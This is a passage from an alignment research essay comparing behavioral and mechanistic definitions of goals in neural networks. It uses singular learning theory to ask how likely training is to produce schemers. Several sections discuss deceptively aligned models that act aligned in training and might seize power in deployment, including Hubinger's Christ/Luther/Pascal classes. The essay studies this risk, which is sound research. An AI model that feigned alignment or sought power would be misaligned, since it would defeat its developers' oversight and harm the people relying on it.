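We can predict all of this if we know the program's procedure, but not if we know only that it sorts correctly. The main argument for mechanistic definitions is that they predict more when they are correct. For example, induction heads are components of language models that help to continue repeated patterns. We can define them behaviorally, as components that copy the word that followed the current word last time, or mechanistically, as components that do this by using information from an earlier component about which word came before which. We need the mechanistic definition to predict that disabling the earlier component should stop the copying.

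*Behavior versus structure* makes a strong version of this argument, claiming that agent-like behavior on some inputs need not continue on others, whereas agent-like structure implies that it will. A complete description of a network determines its output on every input, but running the network also gives those outputs. Researchers usually have only a partial description, such as "this part searches for plans", and other parts of the network may override the search in new situations. A mechanistic definition can also be wrong. Chemists once explained fire as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Anyone who instead defined fire as the hot, bright thing that burns wood could still identify it.

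### Goals as representations that guide planning

To apply this approach to goals, we need to say which internal computations count as having a goal. In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo defines a policy's goals as representations of features of outcomes, stored in its weights, that correlate strongly with the policy's own estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe a policy as planning toward its goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to a favored set of outcomes.

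Ngo calls a goal final if its correlation with value persists when we hold other features fixed, and instrumental if the correlation mostly disappears. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which required a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. In testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys that it could not use. To find out whether keys were a final goal, we could compare the agent's value estimates for outcomes with equal numbers of open boxes but different numbers of keys. If extra keys raise the estimate, the agent values them for their own sake.

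The definition is easiest to apply to an agent with separate parts. Ngo and colleagues use PlaNet, an agent from 2018 that learns a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model, which scores states. At each step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions and predicts the states s₁, …, s_H that each would lead to. It then scores the sequence by its total predicted reward,

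r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_H)

and uses the scores to refine its plan. Replacing the reward model can change what the agent pursues, while improving the transition model makes it better at pursuing the same thing. If the reward model favors the right end of the level over the coin, a better transition model will only take the agent past the coin more reliably.

Most networks have no labeled parts like these. Ngo and colleagues allow for a single network that represents outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly, and in 2022 they said it was an open question how much existing networks did this. DeepMind researchers had found some neurons in an agent for the video game Quake III that became active when an opponent took the agent's flag, and others that became active when a teammate held a flag. Ngo thought it would be very strange if the agent did not somehow track which of the two situations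 was better, but acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how the neurons affected its actions.

Representing an outcome is different from aiming at it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". Even when a system represents a whole proposition, it might believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it. A network that represents a coin at the far end of a level may only be recording where the coin is. Ngo's definition deals with this by requiring the representation to track estimated value.

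Examining an agent's internals can also help separate its goals from its beliefs, which behavior alone cannot do. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids toward a goal square. They trained a classifier to reconstruct a map from the model's activations, showing where it represented itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have come from a faulty internal map. However, the reconstructions were imprecise, and the model's moves generally fit the real grid better than the reconstructed one.

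The behavioral rule puts every parameter setting in exactly one class. Under Ngo's definition, however, a policy can belong to several sets, because it can have several goals, some aligned and some misaligned. A policy that has learned no goals belongs to none of these sets, and Ngo considers it neither aligned nor misaligned.

### From goal-directed behavior to goal-directed mechanism

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), Mark Xu, whom Hubinger mentored, explored whether a network that behaves as though it has a goal also has a mechanism of this kind. He started with an analogy from computer science. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string of symbols, moving among a fixed number of states, and then accepts or rejects the string. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state. In a nondeterministic automaton, a symbol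 can lead to several possible next states, and the machine accepts the string if any sequence of choices ends in an accepting state.

Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings, though it may need far more states. To recognize strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024. Whether a machine is nondeterministic therefore cannot depend on its input-output behavior alone. Xu calls a machine behaviorally nondeterministic if its behavior is simpler to describe as nondeterministic, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions are nondeterministic. A deterministic automaton that emulates a nondeterministic one meets only the behavioral definition.

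Similarly, a network is behaviorally goal-directed if describing it as pursuing a goal helps to predict its actions. It is mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal. Xu proposed seven conjectures linking the two:

| Concerns | If an agent … | then it … |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | is behaviorally goal-directed | is also mechanistically goal-directed |
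| Optimization | tends to achieve its goal | has explicit optimization |
| Optimization | achieves its goal efficiently | applies a lot of optimization power |
| Optimization | achieves its goal reliably | has a robust optimization mechanism |
| Goal | appears to have a goal from a low-entropy distribution (roughly, one of a few likely candidates) | represents that goal explicitly |
| Goal | has a goal that generalizes desirably | has a goal formulated in high-level concepts |
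| Goal | has a large-scale goal over a long time horizon | has a simple goal |

Xu expected these conjectures to hold only under certain assumptions, perhaps that the goal is complicated enough and the environment diverse enough. Several terms also need defining, such as what makes an optimization mechanism robust. If the conjectures are true, the behavioral and mechanistic views will mostly agree about which capable agents have goals. The main reason to doubt them is that a collection of heuristics might reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments, which Xu lists as an open question. Heuristics seem most likely to suffice for simple proxies. For example, an agent can go right without planning, by holding down one button and jumping at obstacles. A schemer has to work out what its developers want and when to stop cooperating, so it is a better candidate for explicit optimization.

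Xu gives two maze-solvers as an example of one behavior with two mechanisms. One uses good heuristics, while the other uses depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it goes before backing up. Shimi replied in a comment that the two could easily behave the same on the mazes used for training and testing, but would not do so in every maze. If they did, the internal difference would be irrelevant.

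### Do networks learn programs?

A mechanistic rule is useful only if trained networks contain mechanisms that people can recognize and compare. In the January 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman hypothesizes that deep learning works by searching for simple programs that explain the data. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each operate on only a few inputs.

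The clearest evidence comes from small networks that learn to add two numbers modulo 113, meaning that they give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. In the experiment Furman describes, a network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs soon got all of those right but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly perfect. Around the same time, a new structure appeared in its weights. The network now placed the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock face, and added them by adding angles. It scored each possible answer c to the sum a + b by a formula of the form

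score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over a few frequencies k

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, while the cosines partly cancel at wrong answers. Researchers confirmed each piece's role by removing it and observing the effect.

Furman's other main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Researchers traced the connections into a neuron that responds to dog heads back to neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Simpler detectors, such as those for edges, contribute to many larger ones, much as a single subroutine can be used in many parts of a program.

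Furman concludes that a program is more than the function it computes. A complete lookup table for addition modulo 113 would give the same answers as the trigonometric algorithm, but the two would be different programs. This view individuates whole networks by their mechanisms. In the experiment, behavior was enough to tell the two kinds of solution apart, because the network that had memorized its training pairs failed on the others.

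Such clear results are rare, as Furman acknowledges, and most networks look messy inside. Furman suggests that they may look messy because researchers are studying them at the wrong level. Neuroscientists who studied a games console's processor one transistor at a time would also see a mess, even though the chip runs programs. This is a reasonable defense of the hypothesis, but not evidence for it. The examples also concern algorithms rather than goals, since a network that adds numbers has a mechanism but doesn't plan toward anything.

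Furman raises a more basic difficulty with dividing parameter space by program, which is that programs are discrete while parameters are continuous. If we move gradually from a setting that implements program A to one that implements program B, the network's behavior changes smoothly, and there is no obvious point where the program switches. We also can't group settings just because their mechanisms are nearly the same, since a chain of tiny changes could connect any two programs. Furman thinks a solution will require a mathematical theory of the space of programs, which does not yet exist.

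### How alike must two mechanisms be?

Even with such a theory, mechanists would have to decide how much detail to count. There are at least four options:

| Two parameter settings match if they have … | Effect on the classification of goals |
|---|---|
| the same weights, up to symmetry | splits one goal into an enormous number of classes |
| the same circuit | splits a goal that different circuits can pursue |
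| the same algorithm, including its goal | groups networks that pursue the same goal in the same way |
| the same planner, whatever its goal | puts intended and proxy goals in one class |

The strictest rule ignores only changes that leave every network of a given design computing the same function, such as reordering the neurons in a layer. Valle Pérez and colleagues' small network, with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, has almost 10^96 such reorderings. The rule puts all of these in one class, but changing a single weight by a millionth usually puts the network in a different class. Two coin-seeking agents trained from different random starting points would almost certainly count as having different goals.

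Comparing circuits ignores small differences in weights, but it can still separate networks that do the same job. Researchers have found two circuits for modular addition, called the clock and the pizza. On a 12-hour dial, the clock circuit adds 1 and 5 by adding their angles, which gives 6. The pizza circuit takes the midpoint of the two positions on the dial, which lies in the direction of 3, and later layers turn this into 6. Training settings can determine which circuit a network learns, and some networks contain both.

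McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both circuits implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem finds a number from its remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be on the list 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Groups of neurons in the networks similarly narrow the answer to overlapping sets of candidates. McCracken and colleagues compare the shared algorithm to breadth-first search, which is the same method of exploring connected points whether the programmer stores them in a linked list or a queue.

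Goals complicate the idea of "the same algorithm", because a goal can be part of a program or data that the program reads. A sorting program that accepts any ordering rule is the same program whether it sorts by name or by date. Similarly, a version of PlaNet that seeks the coin and one that seeks the right end of the level could be the same planner with different reward models. If we classify networks by their planner alone, those with the intended goal and those with the proxy fall into one class, and the classification can't tell us which goal training produced. To distinguish them, a mechanistic rule must include the content of the goal as well as the process that pursues it.

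Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model prompts that listed several sub-tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified a set of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, whose outputs encoded which sub-task came next. When they made 250 of these heads read the task list from a different prompt, the model carried out that prompt's sub-task about 94% of the time, even in another programming language. The model's parameters did not change, so a model at a single point in parameter space can pursue many sub-goals, depending on its input. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are currently active, which a network would hold in its activations, from lasting dispositions, which it would hold in its weights. A comparison of volumes in parameter space therefore has to concern dispositions, meaning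 which goals the network would adopt in which circumstances.

Goals also differ in how specific they are. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants the cheese now or would accept it later. It is generally hard to distinguish a goal with n conditions from one with n + 1. A mechanist can look for a representation of the extra condition, but this works only if the network represents its goal explicitly.

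### Networks without a separable goal

Many networks may not have a distinct internal mechanism for their goals. Belrose and Pope doubted that training would produce a separate goal slot, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue more broadly that goals need not exist as distinct internal states. Different systems can pursue cheese through very different mechanisms, and even one system may use several. Rajcic and Søgaard cite evidence from mice whose brain cells tracked progress through the steps of a task. That structure could serve several possible outcomes, so the mice did not have to represent a particular goal to reach it.

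Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable in the weights because each goal has so many possible implementations. The result is a reason to be cautious about reading goals from raw weights, which may be too fine-grained a description, but it doesn't show that the weights lack the information. If two networks respond differently to the data from the two tasks, running them will reveal the difference, and their responses come entirely from their weights.

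Research on larger models has found goal information that can be decoded but is spread out. Arghal and colleagues could decode some of GPT-OSS-20B's planned moves as well as the map of the grid. But editing its activations in a single layer did not change its behavior, and they had to edit every layer at once. Sen Sharma and colleagues had more success with their attention heads, but they also found redundancy. The coding model still performed well when they stopped 122 of the heads from reading the task, and its performance fell sharply only when they did this to 250.

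Sen Sharma and colleagues also found evidence that the coding model repeatedly rereads the task list, compares it with the code written so far, and works out what remains to be done, rather than keeping a sub-goal in one lasting internal state. They note that this would not count as a goal on accounts that require one representation to persist throughout the action, but it would count on accounts like the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, which require only that the goal's content be explicitly represented whenever it causes behavior. The goal in these experiments came from the prompt, whereas a schemer's long-term goal would have to come from training. Finding a separable sub-goal in a coding model therefore does not show that training leaves separable goals in the weights.

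A mechanist can respond by loosening the definition. Ngo and colleagues do not require a goal slot, and a representation spread over many components could still track value and guide planning. But a looser definition is harder to check, and it makes it harder to tell when two networks have the same goal. The other option is to keep the strict definition and accept that some networks have no goals. A comparison of intended and proxy goals would then cover only part of parameter space, and predicting what training produces would also require estimating how large that part is.

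## Which parameter sets each view compares

The behavioral and mechanistic views would group parameter settings differently even if every trained network had a goal. If we write these groups as sets, we can work out when the choice of view changes a prediction about training.

### Equal loss, equal behavior and shared mechanism

Arguments about ties in training concern the settings with the lowest possible loss. Lau and colleagues call these the optimal parameters:

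W₀ = {θ : no other setting has a lower loss than θ}

If some settings fit the training data perfectly, W₀ is the set of zero-loss parameters.

In its strictest form, the behavioral view groups a setting θ with every setting that computes the same function:

B(θ) = {θ′ : f_θ′(x) = f_θ(x) for every input x}

*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* calls this set the fiber of θ. If we require agreement only on a smaller set of inputs D, we get a larger set, B_D(θ). The mechanistic view picks a kind of internal computation, k, and collects the settings that use it:

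A(k) = {θ : the network with parameters θ produces its outputs by a computation of kind k}

Parameter settings that compute the same function have the same loss, so B(θ) lies either entirely inside W₀ or entirely outside it. A(k) can lie partly inside, because two agents might plan in the same way but only the one with an accurate model of the game might reach zero loss, while the other's model is slightly wrong. When we compare networks that all reach zero training loss, we therefore have to compare only the parts of the mechanistic sets that fall inside W₀.

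Two networks in W₀ can behave differently even on the training inputs. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner of the grid that Elliott and colleagues used, and the mouse starts in the bottom-right corner. The mouse has to make ten moves up and ten moves left, in any order, so it has 184,756 possible routes, all of which earn the same reward. For prediction tasks, singular learning theory often rules out such differences by assumption. Lau and colleagues list as one of its standard conditions that all optimal parameters give the same predictions on the training distribution.

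Away from the minimum, equal loss is even weaker evidence that two parameter settings implement the same function. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out that different functions can have the same average performance. For example, two image classifiers could each get ten out of 1,000 images wrong but differ in which ten.

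Whether W₀ contains networks that pursue a proxy depends on the training levels, as it did in CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy there at the true goal's expense. When such levels appear with any positive probability, agents that do this have a higher loss and so are not in W₀.

### How behavior and mechanism cross-cut

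Within W₀, each view can group networks that the other separates. For example, one network might add modulo 113 using angles, as before, another might add using a lookup table, and a third might subtract using angles. The behavioral view groups the two that add. A mechanistic view that treats "arithmetic with angles" as one kind of computation groups the two that use angles.

Whether mechanistic classes cut across behavioral ones depends on how much detail the mechanistic description includes. A description complete enough to determine every output would separate a network that adds from one that subtracts, and each mechanistic class would lie inside a single behavioral class. Researchers usually have only partial descriptions, which can separate networks that behave the same way and group together networks that behave differently.

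Settings that share a function can also differ in their local learning coefficient, λ. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) studied Turing machines, which are idealized computers that follow a table of instructions. They turned the set of machines into a continuous parameter space by allowing a machine to misread its instructions with some probability. Two machines that compute the same function can have different values of λ, and with enough data the Bayesian posterior assigns more probability to the neighborhood of the machine with the lower value. Similarly, in every training run by Elliott and colleagues, the estimated λ gradually fell after the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, while the policy hardly changed.

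A small example from economics shows how one set of predictions can have two coefficients. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, imagines a worker trying to explain a stalled career. The worker's model has two parameters between 0 and 1: ability, q, and circumstances, c. It predicts that two measures of success will average q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In fact both average zero. The model's error is

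K = ½q²[(c − d)² + (q − c)²]

The error is zero if the worker has no ability (q = 0), whatever the circumstances. It is also zero at the single point q = c = d, where the worker has some ability but circumstances exactly cancel it. Both explanations predict the same data, so they belong to one behavioral class.

Jin calls the line q = 0 and the point two narratives. The near-perfect fits around the line form a strip whose width shrinks as the square root of the tolerance, so λ = ½. Those around the point form a small disc whose area shrinks in proportion to the tolerance, so λ = 1. After t observations, the posterior odds in favor of "no ability" are of order t^½. The worker therefore comes to blame ability, although the other explanation fits the data equally well.

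### Why exact classes have no volume

To compare behavioral classes by volume, we have to loosen the requirement that outputs match exactly. Suppose the weights x and y in the earlier two-weight network, which outputs y·x·u, range from −1 to 1. The settings that output exactly 0.5u form the two curves where xy = 0.5. These curves have no area, so a random draw has probability zero of landing on them. If we accept any xy between 0.49 and 0.51, the settings cover an area of about 0.028, or 0.7% of the square.

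The same is true of larger networks whose outputs vary continuously. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2024) proves a result for ReLU networks with D parameters and any finite batch of inputs. Near almost every setting, we can choose coordinates so that some number r of them change the outputs on the batch and the other D − r do not. The settings that match exactly on the batch therefore form a surface of dimension D − r, which has zero volume whenever r is at least 1. This condition always holds in the networks the paper studies, because changing the output neuron's bias, a number added to its output, changes every output.

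A ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 25 parameters. Each of the six hidden neurons allows one rescaling of its weights that leaves the function unchanged, so at most 19 independent directions change the function. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) shows that deep ReLU networks with at least two neurons per layer reach this maximum at some settings. At those settings, an exact class is a six-dimensional surface in the 25-dimensional parameter space. At more degenerate settings the surface has more dimensions, but never all 25.

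Valle Pérez and colleagues could count parameter settings with identical outputs because their network gave yes-or-no answers. For continuous outputs, researchers have to count settings that behave almost identically. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* does this with KL neighborhoods, which contain settings whose outputs are within a chosen statistical distance of the trained network's outputs. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, and a tolerance of 0.01 nats (a unit of information), the estimated probability of drawing such a setting at random is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. This estimate covers only part of the model's behavioral class because the method measures a single region around the trained weights, and reordering the neurons gives distant settings that compute the same function.

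Bushnaq and colleagues define a similar set with a "behavioral loss". For a trained network θ*, it is the average over the training inputs of the squared difference between two networks' outputs:

L_B(θ) = average of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

A parameter setting has zero behavioral loss only if its outputs match those of θ* on every training input. This condition is stricter than having the same training loss, so the learning coefficient for the behavioral loss is at least as high as the one for the training loss. A comparison of "simplicity" must therefore use the same kind of loss for every class.

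Tolerances also mean that "has the same behavior as" no longer divides parameter space into separate classes. Suppose three agents press the right button with probabilities 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and we count a difference of up to 0.05 as the same behavior. The middle agent matches both of the others, but they do not match each other. We can only add the masses of classes that do not overlap, so we have to draw boundaries between them, some of which will be arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the choice of tolerance as an open problem and suggest fitting it to the question, for example by using the typical variation between networks trained from different random starting points.

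### The lowest coefficient in a region

Once the regions do not overlap, we can add their volumes. Suppose a class consists of two regions, with coefficients 8 and 10. Leaving out constant factors, the volume of settings within a tolerance c of perfect is

V(c) ≈ c⁸ + c¹⁰

At c = 0.0001, the terms are 10⁻³² and 10⁻⁴⁰. The region with the higher coefficient contributes one part in 100 million, and its share shrinks with the tolerance. The volume of the whole class therefore scales with an exponent of 8. This is why, as stated earlier, a region takes the lowest of its local coefficients.

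The rule also affects measurements around a single trained network. Researchers estimate λ within a ball around the network's weights, and *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that they must choose the ball's size. If a wider ball includes a more degenerate solution, λ for the region falls, even though the network at the center is the same.

The lowest coefficient describes the class well if it has only a few regions. If it has many, their number can matter as much as their coefficients. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) gives exact bounds on the free energy F, which is minus the logarithm of a region's posterior weight. For K regions,

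lowest F − log K ≤ F of the whole class ≤ lowest F

The class has at least the weight of its heaviest region and at most K times that weight. As the amount of data n grows, log K stays fixed while the terms involving λ log n keep growing, so theorists can ignore log K in the limit. They must still account for it when they argue about thousands or millions of possible goals at a particular n.

### A worked example

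Suppose that several kinds of network have equal training loss after n = 10,000 examples, and that the posterior mass of each region is proportional to n^(−λ), as in the free energy formula without its smaller terms. Each extra unit of λ then divides the mass by 10,000.

A network could have the intended goal in two ways. The part that chooses actions could store a separate description of what the developers want. Or the network's model of the world might already represent what they want, because this helps it make predictions, and the part that chooses actions would then need only a pointer to that representation. Suppose the pointer is simpler than a separate description, and the network can have the proxy goal only in the first way.

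| Goal and how the network has it | λ | Relative mass |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal, built in directly | 10 | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Intended goal, through a pointer | 8 | 10⁻³² |
| Proxy goal, built in directly | 9 | 10⁻³⁶ |

Suppose that both kinds of network with the intended goal behave the same in deployment. Under the behavioral view, we add their masses. The total is almost exactly 10⁻³², about 10,000 times the proxy's mass. Under the mechanistic view, we count the two kinds separately. If we compare only the direct networks, the proxy has 10,000 times the mass of the intended goal.

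Both calculations are correct, but we can use only the behavioral one to predict which of these goals training is likely to produce. The mechanistic comparison leaves out the pointer, which accounts for nearly all of the mass. Someone who compared only the direct versions and concluded that training favors the proxy would be wrong by a factor of 100 million.

Suppose there are also schemers with 100,000 different long-term goals, all using the same kind of planner, and that λ = 9 for each goal, so each has a mass of 10⁻³⁶. A mechanistic rule that counts the shared planner as one mechanism puts them all in one class with a total mass of 10⁻³¹, which is 10 times the mass of the intended goal. If each goal is a separate class, each has 1/10,000 of the intended goal's mass.

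In this case, the mechanistic view groups schemers with different goals together, while the behavioral view may separate them, depending on the inputs. On training inputs, the schemers and the networks with the intended goal all act alike. In deployment, schemers with different goals might do 100,000 different things, or they might all begin by seizing power and differ only afterward. A behavioral rule based only on the seizure of power would group them together, as the mechanistic rule does.

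### What the grouping cannot change

Whichever way we group the networks, training is equally likely to produce one that behaves badly in deployment. Suppose that the schemers and the proxy-seekers behave badly, and that the networks with the intended goal behave well. The grouping changes which class is most probable but does not move any mass:

| Grouping | Most probable class | Share of that class | Total share that behaves badly |
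|---|---|---|---|
| By goal, with each schemer goal separate | intended goal | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| By mechanism, with all schemers together | schemers | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| By behavior on training inputs | all of the networks | 100% | 90.9% |

This follows from the additivity of probability. For any set of non-overlapping classes that covers all the networks,

P(bad behavior) = sum over classes of P(class) × P(bad behavior | class)

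If every member of a class behaves alike in deployment, the last factor is 0 or 1. A mechanistic class can contain both safe and dangerous networks, so anyone who uses one has to estimate what proportion are dangerous. For instance, even if we know that a network probably plans toward some goal, we can't estimate how likely it is to do harm without knowing which goals such networks tend to have.

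The choice of grouping does matter to an argument that compares single classes. In the first row of the table, the intended goal is more probable than any other goal, but its share is only 9.1%, so training will probably produce a different one.

An argument that counts classes depends even more on the grouping. If each schemer goal is its own class, there are 100,000 schemer classes and one class for the intended goal. If the schemer goals are pooled, there is one class of each. Neither ratio matches the actual odds of 10 to 1, because counting gives every class equal weight. If λ were 11 for each schemer goal, separate schemer classes would still outnumber the intended class 100,000 to 1, but the intended goal would have 10 million times their combined mass.

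In the same example, judging each class by its simplest member can give the wrong result. The lowest λ is 9 among the schemers and 8 for the intended goal, so comparing only these members gives odds of 10,000 to 1 for the intended goal. Adding up all 100,000 equally simple schemers reverses the result. This error is the largest that the log K bound allows. The shortcut is harmless for the intended goal, because its pointer version far outweighs its direct version.

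### Unequal loss, constants and finite data

The example's results depend on exact ties in training loss. If a region's average loss is higher by δ, its mass is multiplied by e^(−nδ) after n training examples. If pretending to be aligned raised schemers' average loss by 0.001, then 10,000 examples would reduce their mass by a factor of about 22,000. They would go from leading the intended goal by 10 to 1 to trailing it by about 2,200 to 1. A difference of 0.00023 would erase their lead. An argument that assumes schemers and aligned models perform equally well therefore works only if their losses are almost exactly equal.

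Constants can matter almost as much as exponents. In Jin's example of the worker, the exponents alone imply odds of 100 to 1 after 10,000 observations. But if d = 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.0001, the strip of near-perfect fits has an area of about 0.028 and the disc about 0.0026, a ratio of about 11 to 1. The exponents correctly predict which explanation is favored and how the odds grow, but they overstate the odds by a factor of about nine.

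The volume law's logarithmic term can have a similar effect. It multiplies the mass of a region with multiplicity m by (ln n)^(m−1), and for n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2. If the intended goal's pointer region had multiplicity 2 and the schemers' regions had multiplicity 1, the schemers' lead would fall from a factor of 10 to a factor of about 1.1. Murfet and Troiani expect that some of these lower-order terms may be significant when the solutions are programs, and they call the learning coefficient a starting point for the theory.

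One set of measurements suggests that constants might even decide the comparison. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* reports that when the tolerance was varied for Pythia 31M, the volume of its KL neighborhood changed as if λ were half the number of parameters, the value for a network with no degeneracy. Published estimates of λ based on the training loss are lower. The paper suggests that the gap may come from measuring outputs instead of loss, or from a bell-shaped prior, which limits how far flat directions can extend. If every network of a given size had the same exponent for its behavior, the exponents would cancel in any comparison between behavioral classes, leaving only the constants.

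Which class is more probable also depends on the amount of data, so a claim that one is more probable than another needs to specify that amount. In the worked example, the odds in favor of the schemers as a group are 100,000/n, where n is the number of examples. The odds are 100 to 1 in their favor at 1,000 examples, even at 100,000, and 10 to 1 against them at a million. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) uses the term "critical sample size" for the point at which two regions switch order when ranked by posterior mass.

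The schemers fall behind only because the example gives them a finite list of separate goals. Goals might instead vary continuously. Suppose training left two numbers in the schemers' goals completely free. If the loss looks like a sum of squares, it would then have two fewer squares than if those numbers were fixed. By Murfet's shortcut, this would lower the whole group's λ by 1. In the example, λ would fall from 9 to 8, the same as for the intended goal, and more data would no longer favor the intended goal over the schemers. Whether a variety of goals acts as a multiplier or lowers λ depends on how networks represent goals, so listing the goals in English can't settle it.

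Nor can we tell how low λ is from how simple a solution sounds. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight, w, between 0 and 1, that mixes two functions:

f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Let f₁ be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and f₂ a table of random answers. The identity function is far easier to describe, but it has a λ of ½, compared with 1/16 for the table. Near w = 0, the weight can move a long way before w⁸ becomes noticeable, so many settings almost compute the table. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and think ordinary networks may behave more sensibly. Still, the assumption that a pointer has a lower λ than a directly built goal would need evidence from real networks.

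At finite n, λ may vary with the loss tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with the loss a²w² + w⁴, where a is small. Far from the minimum, the w⁴ term dominates and the exponent is close to ¼. Very near the minimum, the a²w² term dominates and the exponent approaches ½. With a = 0.1, the exponent is 0.26 at a tolerance of 0.01, 0.36 at 0.0001 and 0.50 at 0.000001. These tolerances correspond roughly to 100, 10,000 and a million examples.

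*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that this problem is severe for real networks. For a network of fixed size, the formula becomes exact in the limit of infinite data, but in the worst case the amount of data required could grow exponentially with the number of parameters. A tiny change to the loss can also turn a perfectly flat direction into a slightly curved one, and with enough data the theory would then treat the solution as having little or no degeneracy. In the essay's example of approximating a large matrix by a product of two smaller ones, many of the matrix's components are small but not zero, and treating them as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. The author still finds the theory useful for intuition and considers quantities such as estimated λ informative, but does not think that exact singularities explain those quantities in realistic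 networks.

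## What the arguments about scheming counted

The masses assigned to schemers in the worked example were invented. People who argue that training probably will or won't produce schemers have mostly counted goals, models, functions or programs rather than estimated masses, and they sometimes don't make clear which they are counting. These counts can differ enormously, and a count predicts what training will produce only if it tracks the mass of the corresponding parameter settings.

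### Hubinger's three classes of model

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher. God wants people who follow the Bible perfectly, and three kinds of person would do so. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it to find out what it says. Blaise Pascal doesn't care about the Bible, but follows it to avoid going to hell.

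Hubinger calls the corresponding models internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned. An internally aligned model has the developers' objective built in, while a corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to it. The two kinds of network with the intended goal in the worked example differ in the same way. A deceptively aligned model is a schemer. All three score perfectly in training, so Hubinger asks how many models of each kind there are. There is essentially one Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are more Luthers, because they can point to the Bible in different ways, such as through different copies. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about almost anything in the long term.

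Hubinger treats this count as a first estimate of simplicity. The larger a class, the fewer bits it takes to pick it out from the space of all models. Picking out the schemers would take two bits if they were a quarter of all models, and ten bits if they were one in 1,024. In this part of the talk, Hubinger assumes that training reaches much the same solution whatever path it takes. He analyzes path-dependent training separately.

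These classes are mechanistic because they group models by why they score well. The schemer class includes every possible long-term goal, while the internally aligned class includes only one. Pooling goals is reasonable for estimating the probability of scheming, but "paperclips" and "staples" are two goals in English regardless of how much of parameter space each occupies.

When someone at the talk asked whether "model space" meant functional behavior or literal parameters, Hubinger replied that the two don't match exactly, but that "it's pretty close". He usually meant either the weights or the functions, with each function defined over all inputs and not just the training data. But the choice between them makes a large difference when counting. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' small network, prior mass varied between functions by an estimated 39 orders of magnitude, so a class with more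 functions could easily have less mass.

### From the whole class to its simplest member

Hubinger also gives a more concrete version of the argument. It splits a model into a world model, an optimization procedure that finds ways to achieve an objective, and the objective itself. He doesn't claim that real models will look like this, but expects the conclusions to generalize. On hard enough tasks, every model with a perfect score has to understand the world and plan well. Hubinger therefore assumes that the world model and the optimization procedure are essentially the same in every class, so that only the last term differs in

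complexity of model = complexity of world model + complexity of optimization procedure + complexity of objective

Hubinger then compares the simplest objective in each class. An internally aligned model has to store the whole training objective. A corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer that always leads to that objective, though a good pointer can be hard to specify. For example, a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother has a very simple pointer, but if a human raises it, the pointer leads to the human. A schemer needs only the simplest possible long-term goal. As the training objective becomes more complicated, both kinds of aligned model become more complex while the schemer stays the same, so he expects the schemer to be the simplest eventually.

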